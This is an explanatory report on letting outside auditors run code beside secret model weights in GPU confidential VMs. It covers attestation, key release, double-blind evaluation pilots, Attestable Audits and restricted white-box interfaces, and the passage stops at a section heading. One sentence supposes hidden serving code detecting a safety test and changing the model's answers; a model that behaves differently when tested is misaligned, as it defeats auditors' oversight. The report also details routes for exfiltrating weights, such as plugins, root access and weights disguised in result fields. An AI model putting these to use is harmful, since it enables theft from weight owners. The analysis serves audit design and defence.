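# Running outside researchers' code next to protected model weights in a GPU confidential VM

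## What a GPU confidential VM protects, and what code inside it can reach

A virtual machine is a complete computer that software simulates on a shared physical server. In a confidential virtual machine, or confidential VM, the processor encrypts and isolates the memory so that the server's owner cannot read it. GPU confidential computing extends that protection to a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic in a large AI model, and to the link between the GPU and the main processor. Chip makers built these features for customers who rent hardware from a cloud company but don't want to trust it with their data. NVIDIA, the main maker of such GPUs, also recommends these features to AI developers to guard against theft of a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model.

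Suppose a developer, the weight owner, wants an outside researcher to examine its model on a cloud operator's server. The researcher, who might be an auditor, an academic or a government evaluator, wants to run their own code, for example to record what happens inside the model or to try a test the developer hasn't written. The owner doesn't want the researcher or the operator to copy the weights. The researcher wants some assurance that the model under test is the real one and that the owner hasn't tampered with the experiment. The operator has no particular reason to trust either of them with its servers.

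The case is pressing because six US companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of that month, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who wants to run experiments on a secret model, rather than only read documents, needs a special machine.

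A confidential VM does much to protect the owner's weights from the operator, but very little on its own to protect them from the researcher, whose code would run inside the VM.

### How the weights get into the machine

The host is the physical machine and the software that runs virtual machines (VMs) on it. The guest is the software inside one of those VMs. NVIDIA's GPUs rely on AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX to keep the two apart. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an IBM Research and Ohio State University study of NVIDIA's system, describes how this works. Each confidential VM has its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller applies that key to everything passing between the processor and the VM's private memory. The host can read only ciphertext there. The engine uses the same key for every program in the guest,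 so they all read and write unencrypted values.

Encrypted memory does not help the weight owner if the wrong software runs in it, so most of the procedure is checking the software before the weights become readable. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for developers who deploy a secret model on someone else's servers. The owner first builds the guest image, which contains an operating system and everything that will run on it. Under NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image holds only the inference server (the program that loads the model and answers requests), attestation software, GPU libraries and a few start-up components, and it does not allow remote login. The owner encrypts the weights separately and writes a policy that states which software, on which hardware, may have the key.

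The operator then starts the machine. As it boots, the system measures each layer of software by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. It stores these measurements in protected registers. On Intel's processors, one register covers the firmware and four more cover the boot chain, according to documentation from the cloud provider Verda. If somebody alters the kernel (the core of the operating system), a driver, the inference server or a setting that matters to the policy, the measurements change, and the owner has to approve the new ones before the machine gets a production key again.

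Attestation is a signed hardware report of what software the machine has loaded, which a remote party can check. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents anyone from replaying an old report. A client in the guest then collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, together with measurements of the guest. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU's evidence contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as its firmware. The verifier traces the signature back to a key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture, checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates, and compares the records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

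A key service sends the decryption key into the VM only if the evidence matches the policy. This step is called key release. The inference server can then decrypt and load the weights.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Confidential computing removes the host's software from it but leaves everything in the guest, which is a lot of code. NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* acknowledges that the model provider has to build, harden, sign and keep updating a full operating-system image or a tightly controlled equivalent. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* also requires any component that can see plaintext weights, prompts, responses or intermediate values to be inside the attested boundary. This is a sensible precaution for an owner who wrote all the components, but it means the design does not allow for a component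 inside the boundary that the owner distrusts.

### What the GPU adds

The GPU is outside the processor's encrypted memory, and the operator could tap the PCIe connection between them. When the NVIDIA driver loads in the guest, it carries out a key exchange with the GPU, and both derive session keys from the shared secret. The guest then encrypts what it sends and places it in a bounce buffer, a staging area of memory that the host can see. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, which a hardware firewall closes to the host. Results return by the same route in reverse. Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper, can encrypt the connection directly and skip the staging area if the processor and drivers support it.

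Code and data are unencrypted inside the protected region. A GPU can't compute on encrypted data, so, as Gu and colleagues note, code and data must eventually be in its memory as plaintext. The weights stay there as plaintext for as long as the model runs.

Gu and colleagues also tested how well the barrier keeps the host out. Their program acted as a hostile host and read the whole 16-megabyte control register space of an H100, a Hopper GPU, four bytes at a time. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned actual values. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did (1,042 fields), and nearly all the rest returned zeros. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all the remaining fields do. The researchers also found that messages between the driver and GPU have encrypted contents but mostly plaintext bookkeeping data, which a host could use to follow and perhaps reorder the commands. They couldn't reach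 a conclusion about the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA keeps that software closed. The barrier has some gaps, but they fall far short of letting the operator read a model.

On an H100, eight engines copy data to and from the main processor over the encrypted link. Each engine has one pair of keys for ordinary programs and one pair for the kernel, and every channel on an engine shares the same keys. The encryption therefore separates the guest from the host, but it does not separate the researcher's code from other programs in the guest.

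### Whom NVIDIA protects the weights against

NVIDIA's document for the feature's early release, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), states the goal of protecting all application code and data in the VM from being read or altered "by the host". *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives the same goals in almost the same words, and the same lists of threats in and out of scope.

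The hardware did change. When a VM has several GPUs, Hopper leaves the traffic between them over NVLink (NVIDIA's own link) unencrypted, and Blackwell encrypts it. The 2023 paper also listed a mode that would give a VM part of a GPU. The 2025 paper lists only whole GPUs, so it offers no partitioning that might have kept two parties apart. Both papers describe software attacks as attempts to reach memory or GPUs that do not belong to the attacker. A researcher's program inside the VM differs from that attacker because the operator has assigned the GPU to the same VM.

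*Trust & Threat Model*, in NVIDIA's reference architecture (last updated 1 June 2026), says the design protects against a host administrator who reads guest memory, theft of unencrypted weights from disk, and more generally anyone with privileged access to the infrastructure. The threats it does not protect against include a malicious guest image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code inside the VM, an application that logs the data it handles, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service. Side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) and physical attacks are also outside the guarantee. A parallel edition for Kubernetes, the container-management system, has nearly the same list.

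The most relevant exclusion is vulnerable inference code. If an attacker gets into the VM through a bug in the server, the hardware offers no further protection, and NVIDIA does not claim that it does. A researcher whom the owner allows to run code in the VM starts from the same position without needing a bug. The design does not account for such a researcher. NVIDIA's table of responsibilities lists seven parties, from the model provider to the end user, and none is an outsider who runs their own code beside the weights.

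France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, takes a similar view in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). It says the technology makes attacks harder for the host and for other tenants on the same physical machine, but warns of vulnerabilities and a lack of security certifications. The benefit it describes does not cover attacks by a second party inside the same VM.

### Four places to run a researcher's code

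What outside researchers' code can reach depends on where in the guest it runs. The access described below results from how Linux and CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPU programs, normally share a machine's resources, and doesn't require a bug. The same rules apply inside a confidential VM. One build that NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes as validated uses ordinary Ubuntu Linux as its guest.

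Three things in the VM are worth stealing: the weights in GPU memory, any decrypted weight file, and the key that decrypts the weights. NVIDIA's design lets the server write readable weights to storage inside the guest when the policy permits, and temporary copies may remain until shutdown. Encryption protects that storage from the host, but the guest's operating system decrypts it for any program with permission to open the file. The key is tiny, but it is all a thief needs to read the encrypted weights after obtaining them from outside the VM, where they are kept on the operator's storage or a download service.

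A plugin in the inference process is the most convenient setup for research but the worst for secrecy. The plugin might be a Python function that the server calls after each layer of the model to record the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input. It shares the server's main memory and its GPU context, which is the GPU address space and state that belong to one process. Code in that context can read everything mapped there, including the weights, which must be mapped there for the model to run. In PyTorch, which many inference servers use, one standard call returns every weight tensor by name and another copies a tensor to main memory. Hiding the model behind a wrapper would not prevent access, because a plugin that can run arbitrary code can search the process's memory. The plugin can also open any file the server can open, and it will find the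 key if the server handled the key without erasing it.

If the researcher's code runs as a separate process under the server's user account, it has its own memory space and GPU context, and its GPU programs cannot address the server's weights. However, Linux grants most permissions to users rather than programs, so the process can read any weight file or key file that the server's account can read. It can also read a key stored in the server's environment variables (settings that a program receives at start-up, which often include secrets). Where the system settings allow, the process can attach to the server as a debugger, read its memory and make it run new code, which gives it all the access a plugin has. Ubuntu by default lets an ordinary process attach only to its own descendants, which prevents this attack but leaves the files readable. An attacker might instead modify a Python library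 that the account owns and wait for the server to restart.

A separate container protects the weights better. A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives its own view of files, accounts and running programs. With careful settings, the researcher's container has no view of the server's files or processes, and if it is allowed to use the GPU, it gets a separate GPU context. By design, it can reach neither the weights nor the key. But it still makes calls to the same guest kernel and, with GPU access, the same GPU driver, so the separation depends on the security of that software, and both drivers and container tools have had known flaws. Careless settings can also undo the separation even when the software has no flaws. For example, a shared folder might contain the weight file, and a "privileged" container has most of the powers of an administrator.

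Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and NVIDIA's Kubernetes design gives each pod its own confidential VM. A researcher's container therefore runs in a separate VM from the weights only if it is in a different pod. If they share a pod, only the kernel separates them.

The last place the code could run is in the guest kernel itself, or in a program running as root, the administrator account. Code there can reach nearly everything in the VM. Root can open any file, read the memory of any process, and usually load code into the kernel, although some configurations restrict this. Gu and colleagues observe that the confidential VM also holds the full privileges needed to configure the GPU, and conclude that any compromise of the VM undermines the GPU's protection too. According to Intel's attestation documentation, the GPU's trust model relies on the processor's protected environment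 to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data flowing to it. The driver in the guest kernel negotiates the secret from which all the session keys derive, so anyone who controls the driver controls the link between the VM and the GPU.

Code in any of these places might also try to request the model's key. In the Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a component inside the VM requests the key from the key service and sends evidence about the processor, GPU, guest, workload, policy and identity. That evidence describes an approved environment but does not obviously identify the program that prompted the request. A researcher's program that can call the component could therefore obtain the key, unless the component checks its callers or the key service refuses a second release. Code running as root could make the request in any case.

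### A 70-billion-parameter model in each place

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each a 16-bit number. Sixteen bits are two bytes, so the weights take 70 billion × 2 bytes, or 140 GB. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 GB of memory each, and the model therefore needs at least two. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe only one way to put several Hopper GPUs in a confidential VM, which is to assign it all eight in the server. If the server spreads the weights evenly, each GPU holds 17.5 GB. (On Blackwell, a single GPU with enough memory could hold the lot. NVIDIA's release notes describe a mode with one B200 GPU to each confidential VM.)

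The table assumes a key of 256 bits, which is 32 bytes.

| Where the code runs | 140 GB in GPU memory | 140 GB decrypted file | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin in the inference process | Readable, 17.5 GB from each GPU | Readable if the file still exists | Readable if the server kept it |
| Another process, same user | Out of reach, unless it may attach to the server as a debugger | Readable if the file still exists | Readable if it lies in a file or environment variable |
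| Separate container | Out of reach | Out of reach, unless the containers share the folder | Out of reach, unless the container can request it |
| Root or guest kernel | Readable | Readable if the file still exists | Readable if it is still in the guest, and otherwise open to a fresh request |

The plugin in the table would usually reach the full 140 GB through eight copies, one in each worker process. Servers commonly run one worker per GPU and often split a large model's layers across all the GPUs, so a plugin in a single worker would see only that worker's 17.5 GB directly. But a server that accepts a plugin will usually load it into every worker.

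Some of the entries are easy to change. Once the model is in GPU memory, the server could erase the key and delete the decrypted file, if it wrote one at all. It would then have to go through attestation again at each restart. This helps a great deal against another process under the same account, because the key and the file are its two easiest targets. It does nothing against a plugin, because the weights have to stay in memory while the model is using them.

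Capping the amount of data that leaves the VM is also a poor way to protect the key. A cap low enough to make extracting 140 GB of weights hopeless would still let a 32-byte key out in the first line of a log file, and an attacker who already has the ciphertext needs only the key to recover the weights.

### Code that arrives after attestation

In its introduction to the Kubernetes design, NVIDIA describes attestation as verifying that no unauthorized process is present to read data or change results. This is fair for the workload NVIDIA has in mind, a fixed image that runs one server and no uploaded code. It becomes misleading once the image includes a program that runs uploaded code, such as a Python notebook. The measurements cover the notebook program, which the owner has approved, but not the script a researcher later sends it. The attestation report would be the same whether that script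 ran a benchmark or copied the weights to a file.

The remedy is a loader that measures each upload before running it. Intel's technology supports this with registers that software can extend but cannot reset while the VM is running. The loader hashes the new code and combines the result with the register's current contents:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(code))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two strings end to end. The register's final value depends on every item and their order, so a verifier with the list of approved uploads can recompute it and would notice an extra one. AMD's SEV-SNP fixes its hardware measurement at launch, so a guest there needs another component, typically a virtual version of the TPM security chip, to keep a running record.

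The key service may have released the key long before a researcher uploads any code, and a new register entry cannot take the key back. If the loader only records code, the owner gets evidence of which program ran only afterward. To prevent unapproved code from running, the loader has to hold the code until someone approves its hash, or the owner has to settle which code will run before the key is released. The record is also only as trustworthy as the loader that keeps it. Code with root access could start another program without going through the loader, and the register's value would not change.

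### Theft that the operator cannot see

The operator of an ordinary rented server can notice a theft by inspecting the machine's memory, scanning its disks or looking for a suspicious file. A confidential VM is designed to prevent these checks, so it hides a thief's copy of the model from the operator as well as the owner's original. If a researcher's program encrypts the 140 GB of weights and sends them over a connection that the policy allows, the operator sees only the encrypted traffic it expects.

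The operator can still count bytes and read destination addresses, and it can cut the network, because NVIDIA leaves availability under the operator's control. That might be enough to catch a bulk transfer, since 140 GB takes about 19 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. It will not catch a key being sent out, or weights leaked slowly inside plausible results.

Someone else therefore has to control egress, which is everything that leaves the VM, including results, logs and error messages. A table in NVIDIA's reference architecture gives this job to the "enterprise data owner", the customer who sends inputs to the model and decides where outputs go and how long to keep them. That makes sense when the outputs might leak the customer's data. In an audit, the nearest equivalent of that customer is the researcher. The same table lists the customer among the parties not to be trusted with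 weights or keys, so the weight owner cannot let the researcher control egress.

The two remaining places for a filter are inside the VM and at a gateway outside it. A filter inside the VM can read results before they are encrypted for sending, but it works only against code that cannot tamper with it or bypass it, so it cannot defend against code running as root. A gateway outside the VM, run by the owner or someone the owner trusts, works even if the guest kernel is hostile, provided that data has no other way out of the VM. The gateway has to read the results unencrypted to judge them, so the researcher gives up some privacy over their findings. Under NVIDIA's rule about plaintext responses, a gateway that reads the model's answers also belongs inside the attested boundary, and the parties must then build, measure and agree on a second machine.

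## Running only code that both sides have approved

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it, wants nothing to run in the confidential VM until the weight owner and the researcher have both approved it. This keeps distrusted programs away from the weights, instead of allowing them there and having a gateway read every result. If each side knows everything that will run and accepts what it does, the two can share one machine without trusting each other. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this approach and reports a trial of it on a commercial Google model.

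In their account, the researcher's test questions are secret too. A developer that sees the questions may train on them, even by accident, and a high score then means little. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary online service hands over the questions in readable form. Trask and colleagues call an evaluation "double-blind" if the owner never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2024) had already proposed that both sides send their material, encrypted, to one confidential VM, which would release only the results.

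### From one customer to two

Trask and colleagues accept that a confidential VM does not by itself protect two parties who share it from each other. If the VM accepts remote logins, an administrator could change the code after both parties have checked it. If it contains a program that one party can't inspect, the program could copy that party's data out. The software in the VM therefore has to protect the parties from each other, and both have to know what it does.

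They illustrate this with the millionaires' problem, a classic cryptography puzzle. Two millionaires want to know who is richer, but neither will tell the other their bank balance. One of them starts a confidential VM with a short open-source program that accepts a balance from each, reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check that the attestation report matches it, and send their balances. They learn only who is richer, because the program can't reveal anything else.

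Cryptographic methods can solve the same problem without special hardware, but they are much slower. When Rajore and colleagues ran a seven-billion-parameter model this way, each test item took about 12 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds in a confidential VM.

The scheme also works with a model and a set of test questions in place of the two balances, as long as both parties can read the program.

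### Approving code that neither side will show

Both sides may want to keep some of their code secret. The owner's inference code can reveal how the model is built, and the evaluator's scoring code can reveal how the test works. This makes approval difficult, because each side also wants to read all of the other's code.

Trask and colleagues answer that a program is made of functions, which are made of smaller functions, and that at some depth these are too elementary to be trade secrets. Model code consists largely of calls to open-source libraries such as PyTorch. The arrangement of the calls may be valuable, but the calls themselves are public, and it is clear which of them use the network. For example, starting a server uses the network, while adding two arrays of numbers does not.

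The owner can therefore black out passages of its code, provided those passages call only methods on an agreed allow-list. No method on the list may send data out of the VM or write it anywhere that would cause it to be sent. OpenMined's tool syft-restrict checks the hidden passages and gives the other party an attestation of the result. The evaluator then reads most of the owner's code and knows that the hidden passages cannot open a connection, without learning what they compute. The evaluator may hide parts of its own code under similar conditions.

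If none of the approved steps can open a connection, no sequence the owner builds from them can either. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the result, because everyone has agreed to let it leave the machine.

### Checking that the approved code is what runs

Reviewing source code is of little use unless the machine runs that code. Attestation supplies a hash of the software the machine loaded, but Trask and colleagues point out that a hash alone shows only that the software is fixed, not which software it is. A reproducible build links the hash to public source code, because anyone who compiles that source in the same way gets a bit-for-bit identical file and therefore the same hash. A party without the time or skill to do this can rely on someone else's rebuild. Honest rebuilders all get the same hash, so a mismatch published by any one of them is enough to expose a substitution.

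The VM also creates a new encryption key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the attestation report. After checking the VM's software, each party encrypts its material with that key so that only that VM can decrypt it.

Some of the processor's firmware is closed-source, so both parties have to trust its maker, AMD or Intel. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer's machine runs the same firmware, so an operator cannot target one customer with a special version.

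Both sides need to approve settings as well as programs. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a system that loaded configuration files after taking its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used one setting in those files to make the machine load malicious code, even though the measured software was exactly what users expected. The auditors found 28 problems, including this one, and eight were severe. Both sides could miss a flaw like this even after reading every line of the approved program, because the flaw isn't in the program.

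### Mock models, approval and the result

PySyft, OpenMined's open-source Python library, manages the procedure. One party rents the confidential VM, which lets it switch the machine off but gives it no other privilege. Both parties then connect to the machine and check its attestation.

The owner can first upload a mock model with the same interface as the real one but made-up contents, and the evaluator can upload a mock set of questions. Each side downloads the other's mock and writes its code against it, so they can find most of the bugs before the code runs on the secret model or questions. If the model uses a standard interface, the owner can name that interface instead of uploading a mock.

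Next, the parties upload the real weights, questions and code. Each party receives the other's code, with any hidden passages blacked out and the syft-restrict report attached, and approves or rejects it. PySyft runs the code only after both have approved. When the parties submit the code, they also decide whether one or both of them will receive the result.

Researchers can use a mock to check that their code runs, but not to find out what the real model will do. If their first result raises a new question, they have to write new code and ask for approval again.

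### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the deliberately small experiment. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, for the institute's confidential data. The shared machine was in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with AMD's SEV-SNP protecting the processor side and an NVIDIA H100 as the GPU.

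The researcher wrote the evaluation against mock assets and could import any third-party package. Staff at both organisations then read and signed all the code that would run, without seeing the weights or the questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code but not its dataset. The researcher who had started the job received the result, and the machine shut down. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture. This did not matter for GPT-2, but it would matter for a model whose design is secret.

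Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. (Beers and Toner give a looser figure of "under two hours" for the run.) Moving the assets, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. People spent the other 27 minutes agreeing on what to do, for a test of five questions on a model that needed no protection.

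### The 2026 pilots with Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had repeated the exercise with real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google does not publish. It ran on a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and one 80 GB H100. The software included PySyft 0.10, Google's own serving code for Gemini and NVIDIA's attestation tools.

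All of this ran in Confidential Space, Google's service for organisations that want to combine data without showing it to one another. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* divides the participants into the author of the program, the operator who runs it, and the owners of the protected data. Google says the service supports cases where these are separate parties who distrust each other. The operator can administer the cloud project but can't change the code or access the data or results.

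Two organisations supplied prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used a reserve set, which no model had processed, from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied a private set of prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

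OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. In the pilots, unlike in the GPT-2 rehearsal, organisations on both sides agreed to put real secrets into the machine.

The evaluations tested the secrecy of the questions more rigorously than the secrecy of the weights. The evaluators only needed to send prompts and collect responses, as any ordinary Gemini customer can. Google's server handled this communication through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. None of the evaluators' code needed access to the weights, whereas some safety research, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge, needs to read or alter the model's activations.

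### Whom the remaining gaps expose

Trask and colleagues report that Google had hoped to run Gemini in the pilots using only layers from open-source libraries, which would have allowed syft-restrict to check the hidden code. Replacing its proprietary methods was too much engineering for the project, so the machine ran some code that the evaluators could neither inspect nor check against an allow-list, which AVERI knew and accepted.

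That gap puts the evaluator at risk, because a hidden routine could in principle have saved the prompts for Google, or detected a safety test and changed the answers. It posed no new danger to the weights, since their owner also owned the code. But it weakens the evidence for the allow-list, because the pilots did not apply one to the code that most needed checking, the secret code behind a commercial model.

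Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the guest operating system and compare hashes, because each build takes Google's private signing keys as an input. However, the source is open, Google publishes the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process. In these pilots, Google owned the weights, operated the cloud and supplied the guest image, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. An evaluator who suspected that Google wanted the questions would have had to trust Google at several points.

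If a different developer's model ran on Google's cloud, the same two gaps would also expose the weight owner, because someone other than the owner would build the image and vouch for it. Intel offers a partial remedy, a verification service for Confidential Space that doesn't depend on the cloud operator. NCC Group's *Public Report* covers an outside security assessment in 2025 of the version that includes this service. Using it would mean Google no longer checked the reports, but it still wouldn't let anyone rebuild the image.

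Trask and colleagues think that the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, and that computing matters less. The owner must find reviewers who can check a stranger's code closely enough to trust it with the weights. The researcher must wait for the review and reveal any part of the method that the allow-list can't cover, perhaps to the company whose faults the test is meant to expose.

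Requiring the owner's approval also lets the owner veto research. Beers and Toner note that OpenMined's deployments have let the owner refuse any research question, and they suggest that legislation could require owners to permit important research they would prefer to decline.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, proposes a second design in which the weight owner doesn't read the test. The auditor agrees on the audit code and data with a regulator, so the owner has to rely on the regulator's judgement and on how the machine is built.

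The protocol has an optional first stage for models that are too large. A confidential VM quantises the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version. For the audit itself, a fresh VM starts from a public image that anyone can rebuild, creates a key pair and attests to both. The owner encrypts the model to the VM's key, and the auditor does the same with the code and data. The VM decrypts everything, runs the audit code in a sandbox (a restricted environment for distrusted programs) and obtains a single aggregated result, R. It then signs an attestation that binds together

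H(model), H(audit code and data) and R,

where H is again a hash function. It publishes R and the attestation in a public log and shuts down.

In the last stage, the public uses the model in another confidential VM, which stops if the loaded model's hash differs from the audited model's. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. This guards against a company passing an audit with one model and serving customers another, which approving the audit code would not prevent.

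Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of confidential VM, without a GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, quantised to four bits per weight. They ran it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summarising) and ToxicChat (responses to toxic messages).

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
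|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential VM, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary machine, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary machine with an L40S GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The confidential VM cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without protection, mostly because it required renting a larger machine. At the paper's prices, it cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The 21.7 times given in the paper's introduction matches the unprotected CPU instead ($2.61 against $0.12 for the GPU). Most of the extra cost comes from running a language model on a CPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

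They also suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that a sceptic can choose which manufacturer to trust. This makes the result more credible but the weights less safe, since a flaw in any one platform would be enough to leak them.

In the published pseudocode, the VM puts the model and the audit code in the same sandbox. This protects the VM's signing logic from the audit code, but it doesn't separate the audit code from the weights. Instead, the weights are protected by the rule that only R comes out. But the audit code writes R itself, the pseudocode doesn't check R's size or form, and the VM makes R public.

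### What approved code can put in its result

The same weakness affects OpenMined's allow-list. Suppose a researcher's hidden function reads a few weights, adds them to an array of scores and returns the array. The function makes no network call and uses only indexing, addition and a return statement, which any list must allow for a scoring program to work. PySyft then delivers the array to the researcher, as agreed.

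Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's hidden code should use only methods that neither leak intellectual property nor use the network. A list of approved methods can't rule out leaks, because whether addition leaks a secret depends on what the program adds and where the sum goes. Elementary operations are safe to reveal because every program uses them, but a programmer can combine them to compute almost anything, including a copy of the weights disguised as a table of scores.

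The allow-list protects AVERI's questions from Google's hidden code much better than it protects the weights from a researcher's hidden code. The result of Google's code goes only to AVERI, so if that code can't open a network connection, it has hardly any way to leak the questions to Google, apart from side channels such as timing. The result of a researcher's code goes to the researcher and can carry information about the weights, so banning network calls is far from enough to protect them.

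The owner could refuse to approve any hidden passage and read all of the code. This would make it harder to leak the weights, but a determined author can make malicious code look harmless. For example, a results file might contain a "model fingerprint", supposedly a hash of the weights that lets others confirm which version the researcher tested. A reviewer might welcome it and fail to notice that under certain conditions the code fills the field with raw weights instead. Third-party packages, which the 2024 trial allowed, give an author far more places to hide such code.

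Reviewers miss serious flaws even when nobody has tried to disguise them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) examines companies that run AI models in confidential VMs and publish their code for inspection. At one company, a weakness that let an insider read customers' conversations went unnoticed in four volunteer reviews of the relevant code, including Miller's own. At another, outside reviewers had examined every software image for months and noted an unprotected control, but they missed the two further steps that an attacker used to run malicious code in November 2026. A developer guarding its most valuable asset would presumably pay for better reviews than these, which were done by volunteers and a small company, but whoever wrote the code would also have more reason to deceive it.

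A mistake in review can do serious harm if there are no other safeguards. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, reports that PySyft up to version 0.9.5 ran approved code inside its own server process, without isolating it or checking it for dangerous operations. Code that got past the reviewer could run any command on the server. The entry rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The Gemini pilots used a later version, which the entry doesn't list as affected, but the flaw shows how much an approval scheme can depend on one reviewer.

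Defenders of the approach have a good reply, which is to limit what may leave. The parties can agree in advance that the only output will be an aggregate score. Rajore and colleagues define one such score as

accuracy = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₜ) / t,

where t is the number of questions and each z is 1 if the model answered that question correctly and 0 if it didn't. With 500 questions there are only 501 possible scores, so one run reveals less than nine bits, however cunning the code that produced it.

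Code that the owner trusts has to enforce the score's format. If the researcher's program writes the score as a long decimal, the researcher can encode other data in the later digits. A short trusted function that accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 500 would prevent this, and a reviewer can check ten lines of code much more reliably than ten thousand. The owner would also have to limit the number of runs.

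The rule suits multiple-choice tests best. AVERI's staff judged Gemini's responses by reading them, so whole responses left the machine in a form that Google could not read. The responses should have been the same ordinary model output that any customer receives, but Google could not check. To release only a score, the parties would have had to put an automatic judge inside the VM and agree beforehand that it was good enough to replace AVERI's staff.

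## Giving researchers a restricted interface

Reviewing every experiment takes time, and a reviewer can miss code that hides weights in its results. The weight owner could avoid both problems by giving researchers a restricted interface instead of running their code beside the weights. Researchers choose from a fixed set of operations, such as recording a particular layer's activations, and send only prompts and settings. Trusted code in the confidential VM runs the operation and returns the result, which researchers can analyse on their own computers with any program they like.

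Supporters of a restricted interface think researchers need to measure the model but don't need a shell (a command line that runs whatever they type) on the machine that holds it. The researchers and the model's owner agree once on which operations the interface will offer. If a result raises a new question that those operations can answer, the researchers can pursue it without waiting for another code review.

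### De facto white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) named this idea "de facto white-box access". An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further), and gradients, which measure how much a result would change if a number used to compute it changed slightly. De facto white-box access lets the auditor run any white-box method indirectly, but not copy the weights.

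Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. Black-box tests might find examples, but finding none would prove little. With access to activations, the auditor could train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way.

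They considered the design of such an interface an open problem. Keeping the weights secret is not enough, because an auditor could reconstruct them from some other values. Releasing a few weights, however, might do no harm. They suggested letting the developer object to particular requests and having someone rule on the objections.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) sorted evaluation techniques by the access each needs and listed the security threats. They proposed combining hardware enclaves with access-controlled interfaces, limits on what outputs reveal, and rules about where information may flow. At the time, they doubted that enclaves could work for models at scale.

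Evaluators still rarely get this kind of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as highly limited and at the developer's discretion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have implemented.

### The 2026 glass-box architecture

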